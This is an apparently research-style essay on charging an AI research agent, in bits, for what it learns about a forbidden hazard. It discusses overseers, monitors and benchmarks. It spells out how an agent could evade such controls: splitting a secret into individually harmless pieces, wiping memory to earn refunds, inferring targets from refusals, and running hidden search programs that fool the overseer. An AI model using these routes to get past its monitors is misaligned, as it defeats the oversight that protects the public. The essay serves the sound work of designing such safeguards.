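*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that a model can legitimately succeed without seeing the question. Given the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model may infer that the question is about recycling and then answer it properly. Legitimacy matters when judging a test's fairness, but it doesn't affect the charge, because either way the agent had a good idea of the answer before it did any research.

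O'Brien and colleagues also tried hiding the options. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. They then gave the model each remaining question alone and measured the probability it assigned to each of the four answers separately. This removes the clues that come from comparing options, but the designers still have to choose which wrong answers to include.

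Newer work mostly criticizes WMDP for measuring the wrong thing. *SciHazard* (2026), a rival benchmark, faults it for testing only whether a model can recall hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still uses the chemistry questions but warns that scores on a forced-choice test don't directly establish a difference in the ability to misuse chemistry. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) sorts biological risks by the stage an attacker has reached and grades a model's responses on a scale with refusal at one end and help with a whole harmful workflow at the other, although it too takes WMDP as the standard point of comparison. Such a scale probably describes danger better than a quiz does, but it gives no list of possible answers with probabilities, so nobody could compute a charge in bits from it without further work.

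The complaint about recall is especially serious for this proposal because the charge is supposed to cover what an agent finds out for itself, and some of that will be new to everyone. The WMDP questions cover only what the experts who wrote them already knew.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

A charge can cover only the values on the list. If the designers leave a value off, its prior probability is zero, and under the ordinary rules of probability, no evidence can raise it. An agent that discovered a new kind of hazard would therefore incur no charge for it.

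The designers could add a catch-all value, "some other hazard", with a prior of perhaps 1%. Becoming certain that such a hazard exists would then carry a charge of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. After that, the agent could work out every detail of the new hazard without further charge, because the catch-all's probability would already be 100%. Someone would also have to recognize that a finding belongs under the catch-all, which requires the general description of danger that the designers lacked.

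They could instead forbid a whole field, on the assumption that unknown hazards will probably turn up near known ones. The unlearning experiments give some idea of what else would be lost. Li and colleagues cut one model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to random guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Its score on college-level biology also held up, but its scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply because the method didn't precisely separate what to remove from what to keep. Li and colleagues did not try this with chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities. An equally imprecise charge would discourage the agent from learning introductory virology, and it would still miss a hazard from a field that nobody thought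 to include.

### When the list points to the hazard

Writing down a precise T can itself be dangerous. If experts narrow a million candidates to the 1,000 that worry them most and list them in the specification, someone looking for one particular dangerous candidate on the list gains about 10 bits by reading it. That equals the charge for learning outright that one candidate works.

WMDP withheld the 122 questions because of a version of this problem. Researchers must also apply for access to a collection of biology papers that goes with the benchmark. The designers of a charge could likewise keep the specification in a separate program that the agent can't read. But if the agent sees its own charges, it can tell that an experiment with a high charge bears on something in the specification.

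A specification that names families of candidates instead of individual members reveals less. But it also lowers the charge for finding a working candidate from 10 bits to 0.66, as the table above shows. Once the agent knows that a family contains a working candidate, it can search all 1,000 members without being charged. Naming only families is useful only if knowing that a family is dangerous is already close to the knowledge the designers want to keep from the agent.

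Using proxies avoids naming the hazard, and it works as long as the agent needs the proxy knowledge to reach the hazard. Experts can judge whether this is true for a known hazard, but they may be wrong when an agent invents its own methods.

### When the agent already knows the answer

If an agent gives the true answer a probability of 99% before it starts, the most it can be charged for learning that answer is 0.0145 bits. In a sense this is correct, because the research has taught it almost nothing. But the designers wanted an agent that doesn't know the answer, and charging for learning can't remove what the agent already knew.

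Current models can already answer many WMDP questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% for four open models on the biology questions. An agent that assigns 86% probability to the right option can gain only another 0.22 bits from learning it for certain. *ICCU* notes that the knowledge in WMDP overlaps substantially with ordinary training data, so designers should expect this problem in any agent that has not been deliberately kept ignorant of that knowledge.

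The program that computes the charge can fail in the same way. Suppose it uses a reference predictor, a separate model whose beliefs about T stand in for the agent's. If that model can work out T unaided, no experiment changes its beliefs, so the charge for every experiment is zero. An agent that didn't know T at the start could then learn it without being charged.

One reply is to let outside experts set the prior. The program would measure the distance from the experts' probabilities to the agent's current ones, so an agent that already knew T would show a large total on the first day. This works where the experts know the subject better than the agent does, but we can no longer safely assume that they do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a result in which a frontier model got 43.8% of troubleshooting questions right and experts got 22.1%. If we treat those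 scores as the probabilities given to the correct answer, the program would measure a gain of nearly 1 bit per question before the agent had done any research, and a 3-bit budget would run out after about three questions.

For an undiscovered hazard, the experts' prior is also partly a guess. If one expert thinks one candidate in 1,000 works and another thinks one in 50 does, the charge for finding a working candidate is 10 bits by the first estimate and 5.6 by the second. The choice of prior may therefore determine whether the discovery fits within the budget.

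Another reply is to use a reference predictor with less knowledge than the agent. It should start with no knowledge of T but be able to interpret evidence about T. O'Brien and colleagues have built models that roughly fit this description, though their aim was to make openly released models safer. They trained language models from scratch after removing documents about dangerous biology. On the 868 harder questions, a model with the strictest filter scored 35% and an unfiltered one scored 43%. When the test did not show the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

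The researchers then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge if someone supplied it. They took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had another model write a question about each. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. This is a weakness in a safeguard, but a reference predictor needs this ability because its predictions have to change when it is given new evidence. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, and it stopped models from using the abstracts. Circuit breaking is therefore a better defence here, but it would make a model useless as a reference predictor, since the model's predictions would hardly change however much the agent had learned.

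Still, the test with abstracts was easy, because its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract. A research agent may have to piece an answer together from raw measurements. The filtered models have 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues did not try to make them competitive with the best models of that size. A strong agent could infer something from a measurement that such a model could not, and the charge would then be too low. The filter also relied on a list of keywords that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents about the hazard, so the filtered models lack only knowledge that someone had already identified as hazardous.

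### A fact with only one value

Mutual information is an average over the values that T might take. If T is a planted code, the designers can draw a new code for every run and measure how closely the agent's final state tracks it over thousands of runs. But a fact about nature or people, such as whether a compound is toxic, is the same in every run. Mutual information estimated from such runs will be zero, whatever the agent has learned, because a quantity that never changes has no entropy.

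A comment under Paul Christiano's forum post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* raises this objection. The post considers whether an AI would answer questions more honestly if it knew too little about people to predict what they want to hear. Christiano concludes that hiding the information probably isn't a good approach, partly because human-made objects reveal how people think, and partly because it is risky to rely on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. The comment is about how to measure success. As in the censoring methods described earlier, designers would train the AI until an adversary could no longer extract the hidden fact from it. This test is informative only if the adversary doesn't already know the fact. But nobody can rerun the whole training process in many worlds where people are different, so the adversary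 can learn what people are like in this one. Limiting the adversary's time or computing power would prevent that, but the AI might then know the fact and hide it well enough to get past a weak adversary.

The objection defeats the naive estimate but still allows for a charge. The probabilities in a target distribution can describe somebody's uncertainty about a fixed fact, just as a doctor can give a patient a 30% chance of having a disease that the patient either has or doesn't have. The posterior shift needs only those probabilities before and after the evidence. But getting from one to the other requires estimating how likely the same evidence would have been if T had taken a different value. That is easy for a noisy sensor with a known error rate, but no one has a credible estimate for everything an agent has read about human beings.

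Designers might try to make the other worlds artificially, by training reference models on documents in which the fact is different. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous biology papers with false information, in one subtle version and one blatant version, and added the results to the training data, hoping to make their models more resistant to learning the truth later. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and on several tests the models did better on the dangerous questions than before. The researchers suspect that rewriting each document separately did not give the models a coherent set of false beliefs. An artificial world would need that coherence, because changing one biological fact affects many others, and a model could use contradictions to infer which version was real.

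## Adding up the charge over many steps

A research agent may run hundreds of experiments, and the designers care about how much it knows about T at the end. The charges for each step should therefore add up to the information the whole run reveals about T. On average they do, provided the program calculates each charge given everything the agent has already seen.

### The chain rule

Suppose the agent sees a result O₁ and then a result O₂. Together they lower the entropy of T from H(T) to H(T|O₁,O₂) on average. Subtracting and adding back H(T|O₁), the entropy left after the first result, splits that fall into two parts:

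I(T;O₁,O₂) = [H(T) − H(T|O₁)] + [H(T|O₁) − H(T|O₁,O₂)]

The first bracket is I(T;O₁). The second is what O₂ reveals to someone who already has O₁, written I(T;O₂|O₁). Doing the same for n results gives the chain rule:

I(T;O₁,…,Oₙ) = I(T;O₁) + I(T;O₂|O₁) + … + I(T;Oₙ|O₁,…,Oₙ₋₁)

The rule still holds if the agent picks each experiment after seeing the earlier results, as any real research agent would. Glukhov and colleagues prove the same rule for their one-sided measure, so designers who charge only for forbidden answers can add up charges the same way.

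A program that charges for each step in isolation replaces every term with I(T;Oᵢ). The sum can then be too high, which wastes budget, or too low, which is dangerous because the agent learns more about T than it is charged for. An overcharge occurs when, for example, the agent reads the first digit of the ten-digit code ten times. The charges add up to 10 bits, although the agent has learned only 1.

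### Harmless pieces

Let A and B be two independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and let T be A xor B, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. An agent that sees only one toss learns 0 bits about T, because 0 and 1 are still equally likely. An agent that sees both knows T and has learned 1 bit. Charging for each toss in isolation therefore gives a total of 0, while the chain rule charges 0 for the first toss and 1 bit for the second, whichever order the agent sees them in.

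*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example with the same structure, in which two people each hold one piece of evidence. Both give a certain event a probability of 1/2. They tell each other their probabilities and neither changes their estimate, although pooling their evidence would have settled the matter. Metering each agent in a research team separately creates the same problem. Two agents can each truthfully report even odds while their shared folder contains the answer, so the program has to calculate the charge from the pooled evidence.

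The example extends to any number of pieces. Suppose nine ten-digit binary strings are random, and a tenth is chosen so that combining all ten with xor, digit by digit, gives the ten-digit code. Any nine of the strings reveal nothing about the code. An agent that reads them one at a time is charged zero for each of the first nine and 10 bits for the last. The zero charges also make the first nine steps hard to discourage in training.

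A budget can still work here. Before the tenth step, the program can calculate that the next string would reveal 10 bits to an agent that holds the other nine, and refuse. But if the program's record is missing even one of those nine strings, the tenth will appear to reveal nothing. The running total also gives no warning, since it is still zero when the agent needs only one more file to work out the code. And the program refuses whichever string comes last, which may be a file that the agent needs for ordinary work.

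### Refunds

The chain rule describes averages. In an actual run, the program has to write down a number after each result, and it could record either the fall in entropy or the posterior shift. Falls in entropy telescope, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

If the charge for each step is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty, the total depends only on its first and last beliefs, and a result that leaves it less certain lowers the total. If the charge is instead the size of the shift from prior to posterior, it is never negative, so the total never falls.

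To see the difference, suppose T is a yes/no question at even odds and the agent has a test that is right 90% of the time. The first reading moves the agent's belief to 90% in either yes or no, and the charge is 0.53 bits under either method. A second, independent reading agrees with the first 82% of the time, which raises that belief to 98.8%. If the readings conflict, the belief returns to 50%.

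| Second reading | Probability | Total fall in entropy (bits) | Total posterior shift (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 82% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Conflicts with the first | 18% | 0 | 1.27 |
| Average | | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The averages match, as the coupling between the two measures requires, but the charge for a single run can be too high. After conflicting readings, the agent has no information about T, yet its posterior shifts total 1.27 bits, more than the 1 bit of entropy in T. Large overcharges can't be common, because the average total never exceeds 1 bit, however many readings the agent takes. At most one run in ten can therefore reach a total of 10 bits.

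The undercharge in the first row is worse. Learning the answer in a single step gives a posterior shift of 1 bit, but two readings that agree leave the agent almost sure for a total of 0.63 bits. The second shift is small because the program measures it from a belief that the first reading had already moved. A cap of 0.7 bits on the running total would block the single step but allow the two readings.

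One remedy is to also record the posterior shift from the original prior directly to the current belief. This shift is 0.90 bits when the readings agree and zero when they conflict. It equals the fall in entropy here only because the prior was even. With an uneven prior the two can differ widely, as in the earlier move from 10% to 90%. The direct shift seems the best of the three figures for capping what the agent knows now.

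This charge gives refunds but, as with the one-sided charge, the agent can't expect to get one by collecting confusing evidence. On average, more evidence moves the belief further from the original prior.

Forgetting, however, should not earn the agent a refund, so a metering program should base its figures on everything the agent has ever seen. If the program measured only what is in the agent's memory, the agent could save the code to a file, clear its memory, collect the refund and read the file again later. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (Zhong, 2020), an economic study of the cheapest ways to acquire information, likewise lets a learner throw information away but returns none of what it cost.

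### Whether splitting saves anything

An agent that is charged for learning has a reason to look for ways to learn the same thing at a lower charge. Some charging rules make this easy. If the designers ignore charges below 0.01 bits because they seem too small to matter, the agent can learn 9 bits without charge by taking a thousand steps that reveal 0.009 bits each. Squaring each charge, so that large leaks are charged disproportionately more, has a similar flaw. A 10-bit code would carry a charge of 100 if the agent learned it in one step, but a total of only 10 if it learned one bit per step.

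Zhong defines an experiment's direct cost as the charge for running it in one go, and its indirect cost as the lowest expected total charge for any sequence of experiments that ends with the same information. The two are equal if and only if the direct cost meets two conditions: it is never lower for a more informative experiment, and it is never higher for learning something in one step than the expected total for learning it in two. The squared charge fails the second condition. Mutual information meets it exactly, because the chain rule makes the expected total the same for one step as for two. An agent charged by mutual information therefore can't lower its expected charge by splitting, merging or reordering its learning.

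A limit on the expected charge at each step, however, may push an agent towards experiments that have a low expected charge but occasionally reveal the whole secret. Suppose the limit is 0.01 bits per step and the agent wants the whole code. It could collect faint clues, or it could keep running the earlier experiment that reveals the code once in 1,000 tries. Both approaches take about 1,000 steps on average and have the same expected total charge. But Zhong (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition*, finds that a learner who is charged for information period by period does best to wait for a rare signal that is accurate enough to act on at once. That result depends on the learner valuing early rewards more than late ones, which is also how designers usually set up reinforcement learning.

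### Paying for evidence instead of knowledge

With mutual information, further tests add almost nothing to the charge as the agent becomes surer of the answer, which some designers may dislike. The first 90%-accurate reading adds 0.53 bits, the second 0.21 and the third 0.12. *The Cost of Information* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2019) argues that this is an unrealistic model of the cost of producing information. It gives the example of flipping a coin that lands the same way 80% of the time to find out which side it favours. Under mutual information, the charge for an unlimited number of flips is only about 3.6 times the charge for one.

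Their alternative, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, is the pairwise charge mentioned earlier, and it starts from axioms. Experiments with the same information content cost the same. Two independent experiments cost the sum of their separate costs, and an experiment that works only half the time, and otherwise produces nothing, costs half as much. With a technical condition on continuity, these axioms leave only one family of formulas:

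C = Σ βᵢⱼ D(μᵢ‖μⱼ)

Here μᵢ is the list of probabilities for the experiment's results when the true answer is i, and βᵢⱼ is the weight on evidence that favours i over j when i is true. For a yes/no target, a test that is right 90% of the time, and two weights that sum to 1, the charge for each reading is 0.9 log₂ 9 + 0.1 log₂(1/9), or 2.54 bits.

| Independent readings | Mutual information (bits) | Log-likelihood-ratio cost (bits) |
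|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 5.07 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 7.61 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 25.4 |

The levels in the last column depend on the weights, so only their growth is meaningful. The log-likelihood-ratio charge doubles with the second reading and then keeps rising linearly, while mutual information cannot exceed the 1 bit that T contains.

Pomatto and colleagues explain the difference with a newspaper. Mutual information was meant to model the reader's effort in taking in the news, and their cost models the newspaper's expense in gathering it. A research agent both gathers information and takes it in, but the proposal is about what the agent ends up knowing, so mutual information is the natural choice for a budget. Pomatto and colleagues' cost might make a better price if the designers want to discourage repeated testing of a suspicion. Going from 90% to 98.8% sure that a particular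 hazard is real could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to act, but the charge for it under mutual information is small.

A program can charge the same for each reading without keeping a history, as straight-line growth suggests, only when the results are independent once the true answer is fixed. The two coin tosses don't meet this condition, because if T is 1 they must differ, so A determines B. The log-likelihood-ratio charge for A alone is zero, because A is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever T is, and the same is true of B. A program that added up these separate charges would again miss the leak.

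An agent can also reduce this cost by splitting an experiment into steps. *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information* (Bloedel and Zhong, 2020) proves that if learning in steps can't lower a cost, that cost must depend on the learner's prior beliefs. The log-likelihood-ratio cost with fixed weights doesn't. Suppose the agent takes one 90% reading and gets a yes. It then runs a follow-up test that gives a signal 10% of the time if the answer is yes and 0.1% of the time if it is no. (After a no, it runs the mirror image.) The follow-up produces an average of 0.53 bits of evidence if the answer is yes and 0.14 if it is no. With equal weights on the two answers, it costs 0.34 bits, even though yes is by then 90% likely. The two steps cost 2.87 bits in total, while a single experiment with the same possible results would cost 3.03. The saving here is only 5%, but an agent trained to reduce its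 charges could look for larger ones.

### A limit that needs no history

Sometimes nobody can keep a complete record. A user can question a language model in separate conversations, and copies of a research agent may work without a shared log. Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound for this situation. If no single step, judged alone, reveals more than ε bits on average, then k steps together reveal at most

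kε + Σ I(Oⱼ; O₁,…,Oⱼ₋₁ | T), summed over j = 2, …, k

The second part, a dependence term, measures how much the earlier results reveal about each new one to someone who already knows T.

For the two coin tosses, ε is 0 and the dependence term is 1 bit, because anyone who knows T and A can work out B. For the ten strings, ε is again 0 and the dependence term is 10 bits. The bound is correct in both cases, but the part that comes from checking single steps is zero.

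The dependence term disappears if the results are independent once T is fixed, or if T determines each result completely. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the second condition could hold when a question has one true answer and everything the model says follows from that answer. Experiments may not meet either condition, because they share instruments, samples and background conditions, which can link their results in ways unrelated to T.

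Such links can also make the bound far too high. If the agent reads the same 90% accurate result twice, it learns 0.53 bits, but the bound is 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.47 = 1.53 bits. The 0.47 is the uncertainty about whether the result is wrong, and it is added because the second copy is wrong exactly when the first is.

The theorem also assumes that someone fixes all the questions in advance. A research agent picks its next experiment after seeing the last result, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. The chain rule covers this case, but only for a program that has the history of earlier experiments and results.

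Even when the dependence term is zero, each step can leak very little information under the bound. Limiting the total to 1 bit over 1,000 steps allows 0.001 bits per step. To enforce such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues propose returning the real answer only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. If the most revealing question could leak 2 bits, the model would give a real answer once in 2,000 tries. They acknowledge that usefulness falls in the same proportion, and an agent that lost 1,999 of every 2,000 results could do hardly any research. Where it is possible, keeping a good record sacrifices much less usefulness.

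### Whether this happens in science agents

The coin tosses are an artificial case, and hazards in real research may not be hidden so neatly. The best evidence so far comes from *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that use scientific databases and software. *SciTrace* builds on SafeScientist, an existing framework whose monitor checks each tool call (a request to a database or program) separately. The *SciTrace* verifier checks each proposed call together with the full history of calls, and it can allow, modify or block the call before it runs.

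They tested both on a benchmark of 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks about risky tool use, across six scientific fields. In 80 tasks, the older monitor approved every call, but a language model that judged the complete sequence of calls found it unsafe. The new verifier caught 63 of these 80 tasks (78.8%). In one biology task, an agent looked up a pathogen's genome, searched for antibiotic-resistance genes and asked for a protein-structure prediction. The monitor approved all three requests, while the verifier blocked the third and suggested a harmless organism instead.

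Detection was worst in information science, where the verifier caught 9 of 14 cases. Swaminathan and colleagues suspect that their description of dangerous sequences fits physical synthesis better than data leaks. The low score in information science is discouraging because linking records from several sources to identify someone is probably the closest everyday equivalent of the xor problem.

They also tested the parts separately on one model. The older framework made safe tool calls 78.1% of the time. Adding only the verifier raised this to 89.7%, while adding only a running risk level, which carries warnings from one stage of the project to the next, raised it to 79.2%. The running level is the highest warning so far, moved up a step when certain kinds of risk occur together, so it can stay low through a long series of low warnings, whereas a budget in bits would add them up.

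So judging steps one at a time does miss hazards that show up in the sequence, at least for this monitor. It is harder to say how often, because GPT-4o decided which trajectories were unsafe. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its safety scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but only 0.62 in physics and materials science. The agents ran on four models released in 2024, and stronger models may combine results that those could not. Checking the history also made each run about 37 to 44% slower. Nobody measured how much information the agents gained, and a judge that finds a sequence suspicious may be reacting to what the agent seems to be aiming at, whether or not it has learned anything.

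In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) compared language models on their own with the same models inside five scientific agents. They made 50 undisguised harmful chemistry requests and counted a request as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 alone failed on 2% of the requests. Inside three of the agents it failed on 20%, 24% and 72%, and inside the other two the rate hardly changed. With the newer GPT-6-Luna, none of the five agents raised the failure rate. An agent can therefore be unsafe even if its model is safe on its own, but Lee and colleagues don't know which part of the agent is responsible. Possible causes include the repeated steps, the agent's instructions and its tools.

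For testing, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting where in a run violations occur, how often a run contains any violation, and how many steps pass before the first one. Averages can hide a rare, disastrous chain of steps, just as an average charge can hide the one run in which the agent assembles all ten strings.

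## Knowledge gained by thinking instead of observing

The chain rule adds up the charges for results the agent sees. But an agent can also learn T by reasoning from facts it already has, and the mutual-information charge for that reasoning is zero.

Suppose a public file contains a scrambled version of the ten-digit code, and anyone can check a guess by scrambling it the same way and comparing the results. If every code scrambles to a different string, a reasoner with unlimited computing power would know the code as soon as it read the file, so the charge for reading is 10 bits. But if the file was public before the research began and the prior accounts for it, T has no entropy left and the charge for reading is zero. In both cases, testing guesses adds nothing to the charge, even though ruling out 512 codes cuts the agent's own uncertainty from 10 bits to 9 and finding a match cuts it to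 zero.

The formula goes wrong because it describes someone who immediately knows everything that follows from what they already know. The same problem arises when philosophers treat information as the set of possibilities that someone has not yet ruled out, which implies that a mathematician could never learn anything from a proof. Jago (2006), in *Imagine the Possibilities*, points out that on this account the logical consequences of a person's information can't be informative to that person, though they often clearly are.

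### A weakness in a published design

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website is authentic. It had come through two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model improved on the best known attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a small version of the scheme, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, although larger keys remain impractical to break. Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) reports that nobody had deployed HAWK and that its designers withdrew it after the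 disclosure.

Reviewers are supposed to find such flaws before anyone relies on a scheme, so this was welcome research. But suppose a charge had "the weakness in HAWK" as its forbidden target. Mythos worked from the published design, published papers and mathematical software, with no laboratory results or secret documents. A charge based on mutual information would fall entirely on reading the design, so Mythos would incur the same charge as every reviewer who read it and missed the weakness. If the design counted as background knowledge, the charge would be zero for everyone. Neither charge would reflect what Mythos discovered in its 60 hours of work.

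Withholding sources wouldn't help much, because an agent that does cryptography has to read cryptographic designs. A cap on computing time would work, but crudely. One well below 60 hours would probably have prevented both this attack and any harmless research that needs as much computation.

### An overseer for computations

*Failures of throttling logical information*, the forum essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) mentioned earlier, treats the result of a computation as a kind of evidence. Its companion essay, *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016), defines a measure of this evidence. A predictor assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations it hasn't run. The "logical information" that one computation gives about another is the change in the predictor's forecast of the second when it learns the output of the first. Several of the formulas compared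 earlier can measure the size of this change.

This measure can be positive where mutual information is zero. In the earlier xor example, the two coin tosses can be replaced with two long, unrelated calculations, X and Y, that each output 0 or 1, where Z is X xor Y. A predictor without enough time for both calculations starts by giving each value of Z a 50% probability. In Shannon's theory, Y alone reveals nothing about Z. But once the predictor has Y, it can spend all its time on X, and TsviBT supposes that its probability for the correct value of Z might rise to 80%, which would be a posterior shift of 0.28 bits.

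The proposed system consists of an agent, a store of computed results and an overseer that contains the predictor. When the agent wants to run a computation, it asks the overseer. The overseer estimates how much the output would sharpen its own prediction of a forbidden computation, given everything already in the store. If the estimate is too high, the overseer refuses. Otherwise the computation runs, and its output goes into the store for the agent to use. Eventually the agent submits a plan.

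In the essay, the forbidden computation is a model of the human reviewer who will approve or reject the plan. For the scrambled file, it would be the search that finds the code. The overseer would let the agent simulate the weather but not test a guess at the code.

The argument that this is safe has five steps:

1. To find a plan that manipulates the reviewer, the agent must be able to predict the reviewer well.
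2. Given the same store, the overseer predicts at least as well as the agent does.
3. So if the agent could predict the reviewer well, the overseer could too, and its entropy about the reviewer's replies would be low.
4. But the overseer has kept that entropy high, by refusing every computation that would have lowered it too far.
5. Therefore the agent can't predict the reviewer well, and can't find the manipulative plan.

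The argument is meant to cover calculations the agent does privately as well as those it requests. If the agent has good reason to expect a computation to help it predict the reviewer, the overseer should be able to recognize that reason.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that manipulation requires good prediction. A simple learning program with plenty of data on human behaviour might find manipulative plans without modelling a person in detail. This objection matters less for a research agent with a forbidden target, because its designers want to prevent the knowledge itself. Both cases depend equally on the assumption that the overseer predicts as well as the agent.

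### Where the overseer fails

The overseer has to predict at least as well as anything the agent runs, and the agent may run programs much cleverer than itself. The agent could request a computation that is in fact an intelligent search program, and the overseer might approve it because it seems unrelated to T. The program could then search for an output that the overseer would wrongly rate as harmless but that leads the agent to T. In the HAWK case, the overseer would have needed to be about as good as Mythos at finding attacks. An overseer only as skilled as the earlier reviewers could have approved the decisive calculation without knowing where it led.

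But the overseer can't be too capable either. One that can already work out T will rate every computation as uninformative, just like a reference predictor that knows the answer beforehand. The overseer has to recognize a step towards T without being able to reach T alone. This seems possible for some targets. Checking one guess at the scrambled code takes one calculation and finding the code may take 1,024, so an overseer with time for ten calculations could recognize the code but would rarely find it. For a mathematical weakness, it's much harder to say how capable an overseer would have to be.

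Even a well-chosen overseer may become unsuitable as the store of results grows. It has to read the store before judging what a new result would add, so a larger store requires giving it more time. Suppose the extra time is enough to test one code for every stored result. After 512 results about the weather, the overseer has ruled out half the codes by testing them itself. After 1,024, it has found the code. Nothing the agent asks for can then change the overseer's prediction, so it will approve a request to search for the code.

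The extra time can also make old results dangerous. In the xor example, suppose Y takes much longer to calculate than X. An overseer that can't make progress on either calculation sees no connection between Y and its prediction of Z, so it lets the agent have Y. Later, when the store has grown, the overseer has enough time to calculate X. It combines X with the stored value of Y and gets Z. The overseer can delete Y from the store, but the agent has already read it.

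Refusals also leak information. The earlier rule that a refusal must not depend on an experiment's result doesn't prevent this, because the overseer's decision depends on whether the computation is relevant to T. Suppose an agent can analyse a design in 32 ways that it considers equally promising, and only one leads to the weakness. If the overseer refuses that one and approves the rest, the agent learns log₂ 32 = 5 bits about where the weakness lies, although the store contains nothing about it.

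The designers could reduce what the refusal reveals by having the overseer also refuse seven harmless analyses, chosen at random. The agent would then have eight candidates left and would have learned 2 bits. The overseer would have to refuse the same seven every time, or the agent could identify the forbidden one by asking repeatedly. The agent would also lose seven legitimate lines of research.

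Deciding before the computation runs raises a deeper difficulty. A deterministic computation has only one possible output, but to work out an expected charge, the overseer must also consider others. It would then need to make sensible predictions about T while assuming something mathematically false, such as an incorrect sum. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, solves much of the general problem of reasoning under this kind of uncertainty. But Benson-Tilsen points out in *Open problem* that it doesn't clarify how to update on the results of computations.

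A perfect overseer would still refuse some ordinary research. In the essay's example, a better method for inverting matrices would speed up many kinds of calculations and might well speed up the forbidden one. When the forbidden computation is a human reviewer, nearly all useful research overlaps with it, because any good solution to a problem people care about is evidence of what people will approve. The weakness in one signature scheme overlaps with much less research, so the proposal looks more practical for a narrow T than for Benson-Tilsen's intended purpose.

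The essay also recommends counting observations and computations together, as "total information". This seems right, since an agent can substitute one for the other. It could compute the code or read it off another computer's screen. A charge that applied only to computations would miss the reading, and mutual information would miss both if the scrambled file was already public.

### What a limited reasoner can use

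The overseer's forecasts come from a single predictor. A more general approach starts from the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call this set a predictive family, V. A rule f in V takes in evidence O and returns a probability for each value of T. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best available rule:

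H_V(T|O) = min E[−log₂ f(T|O)], over all f in V

H_V(T) is the same quantity for an observer with no evidence. The usable information, which Xu and colleagues name predictive V-information, is the difference:

I_V(O→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|O)

The family V must allow the observer to ignore the evidence, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

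Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message encrypted by RSA, a public-key encryption method. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with anything the message is about. But a program that can only process ordinary language gets almost nothing from the encrypted version and a good deal from the plain one. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although by the data-processing inequality no processing can increase mutual information.

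The table gives the charge in bits at each step when an encrypted file contains the ten-digit code. The last two columns show usable information for two families of rules.

| Step | Mutual information | Rules that can't decrypt | Rules that can decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives the encrypted file | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent decrypts it | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent copies the plain text into its notes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

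If the agent has to work hard to decrypt the file, the designers want the middle column, where the charge comes when the agent becomes able to name the code. If each charge is the fall in H_V(T) given the whole record so far, the charges over a run sum to the total fall, as they do with entropy.

V is hard to choose. If V is too weak, an agent that decrypts a file internally and never writes down the plain text incurs no charge, because the record contains only the encrypted file. If V is too strong, the agent incurs the full charge for holding a file it can't read. The designers need rules about as powerful as the agent's own, the same condition the overseer had to meet.

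Records vary in how much of the thinking they include. In the HAWK project, several copies of the model worked together by exchanging messages. Anthropic says one copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found how to make it work. If the program had had access to those messages, it could have charged for the progress as it happened. But the first copy's message already contained the idea, so the program might have applied part of the charge to that copy even though it had rejected the idea.

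Punishing an agent for thinking about T may also make its thinking harder to read. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, a 2022 essay, argues that such punishment tends to make a mind develop a substitute concept that serves the same purpose under another description.

The agent's abilities can also improve during a run. Suppose it has held the encrypted file for weeks and then, while working on something unrelated, discovers a fast way to break the encryption. The designers would have to add the new method to V, and the charge would rise by 10 bits even though the agent has not looked at the file again. Charging for the discovery seems harsh, but waiting until the agent decrypts the file would be risky if it can do so without leaving a trace.

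A fact that never varies is a problem for usable information, as it was for mutual information. If V contains a rule that ignores the evidence and names HAWK's weakness, the usable information is zero. The designers could avoid this by measuring over many designs with different weaknesses. Otherwise, they would have to keep such rules out of V, which requires a way to tell a rule that works out the answer from one that has it built in.

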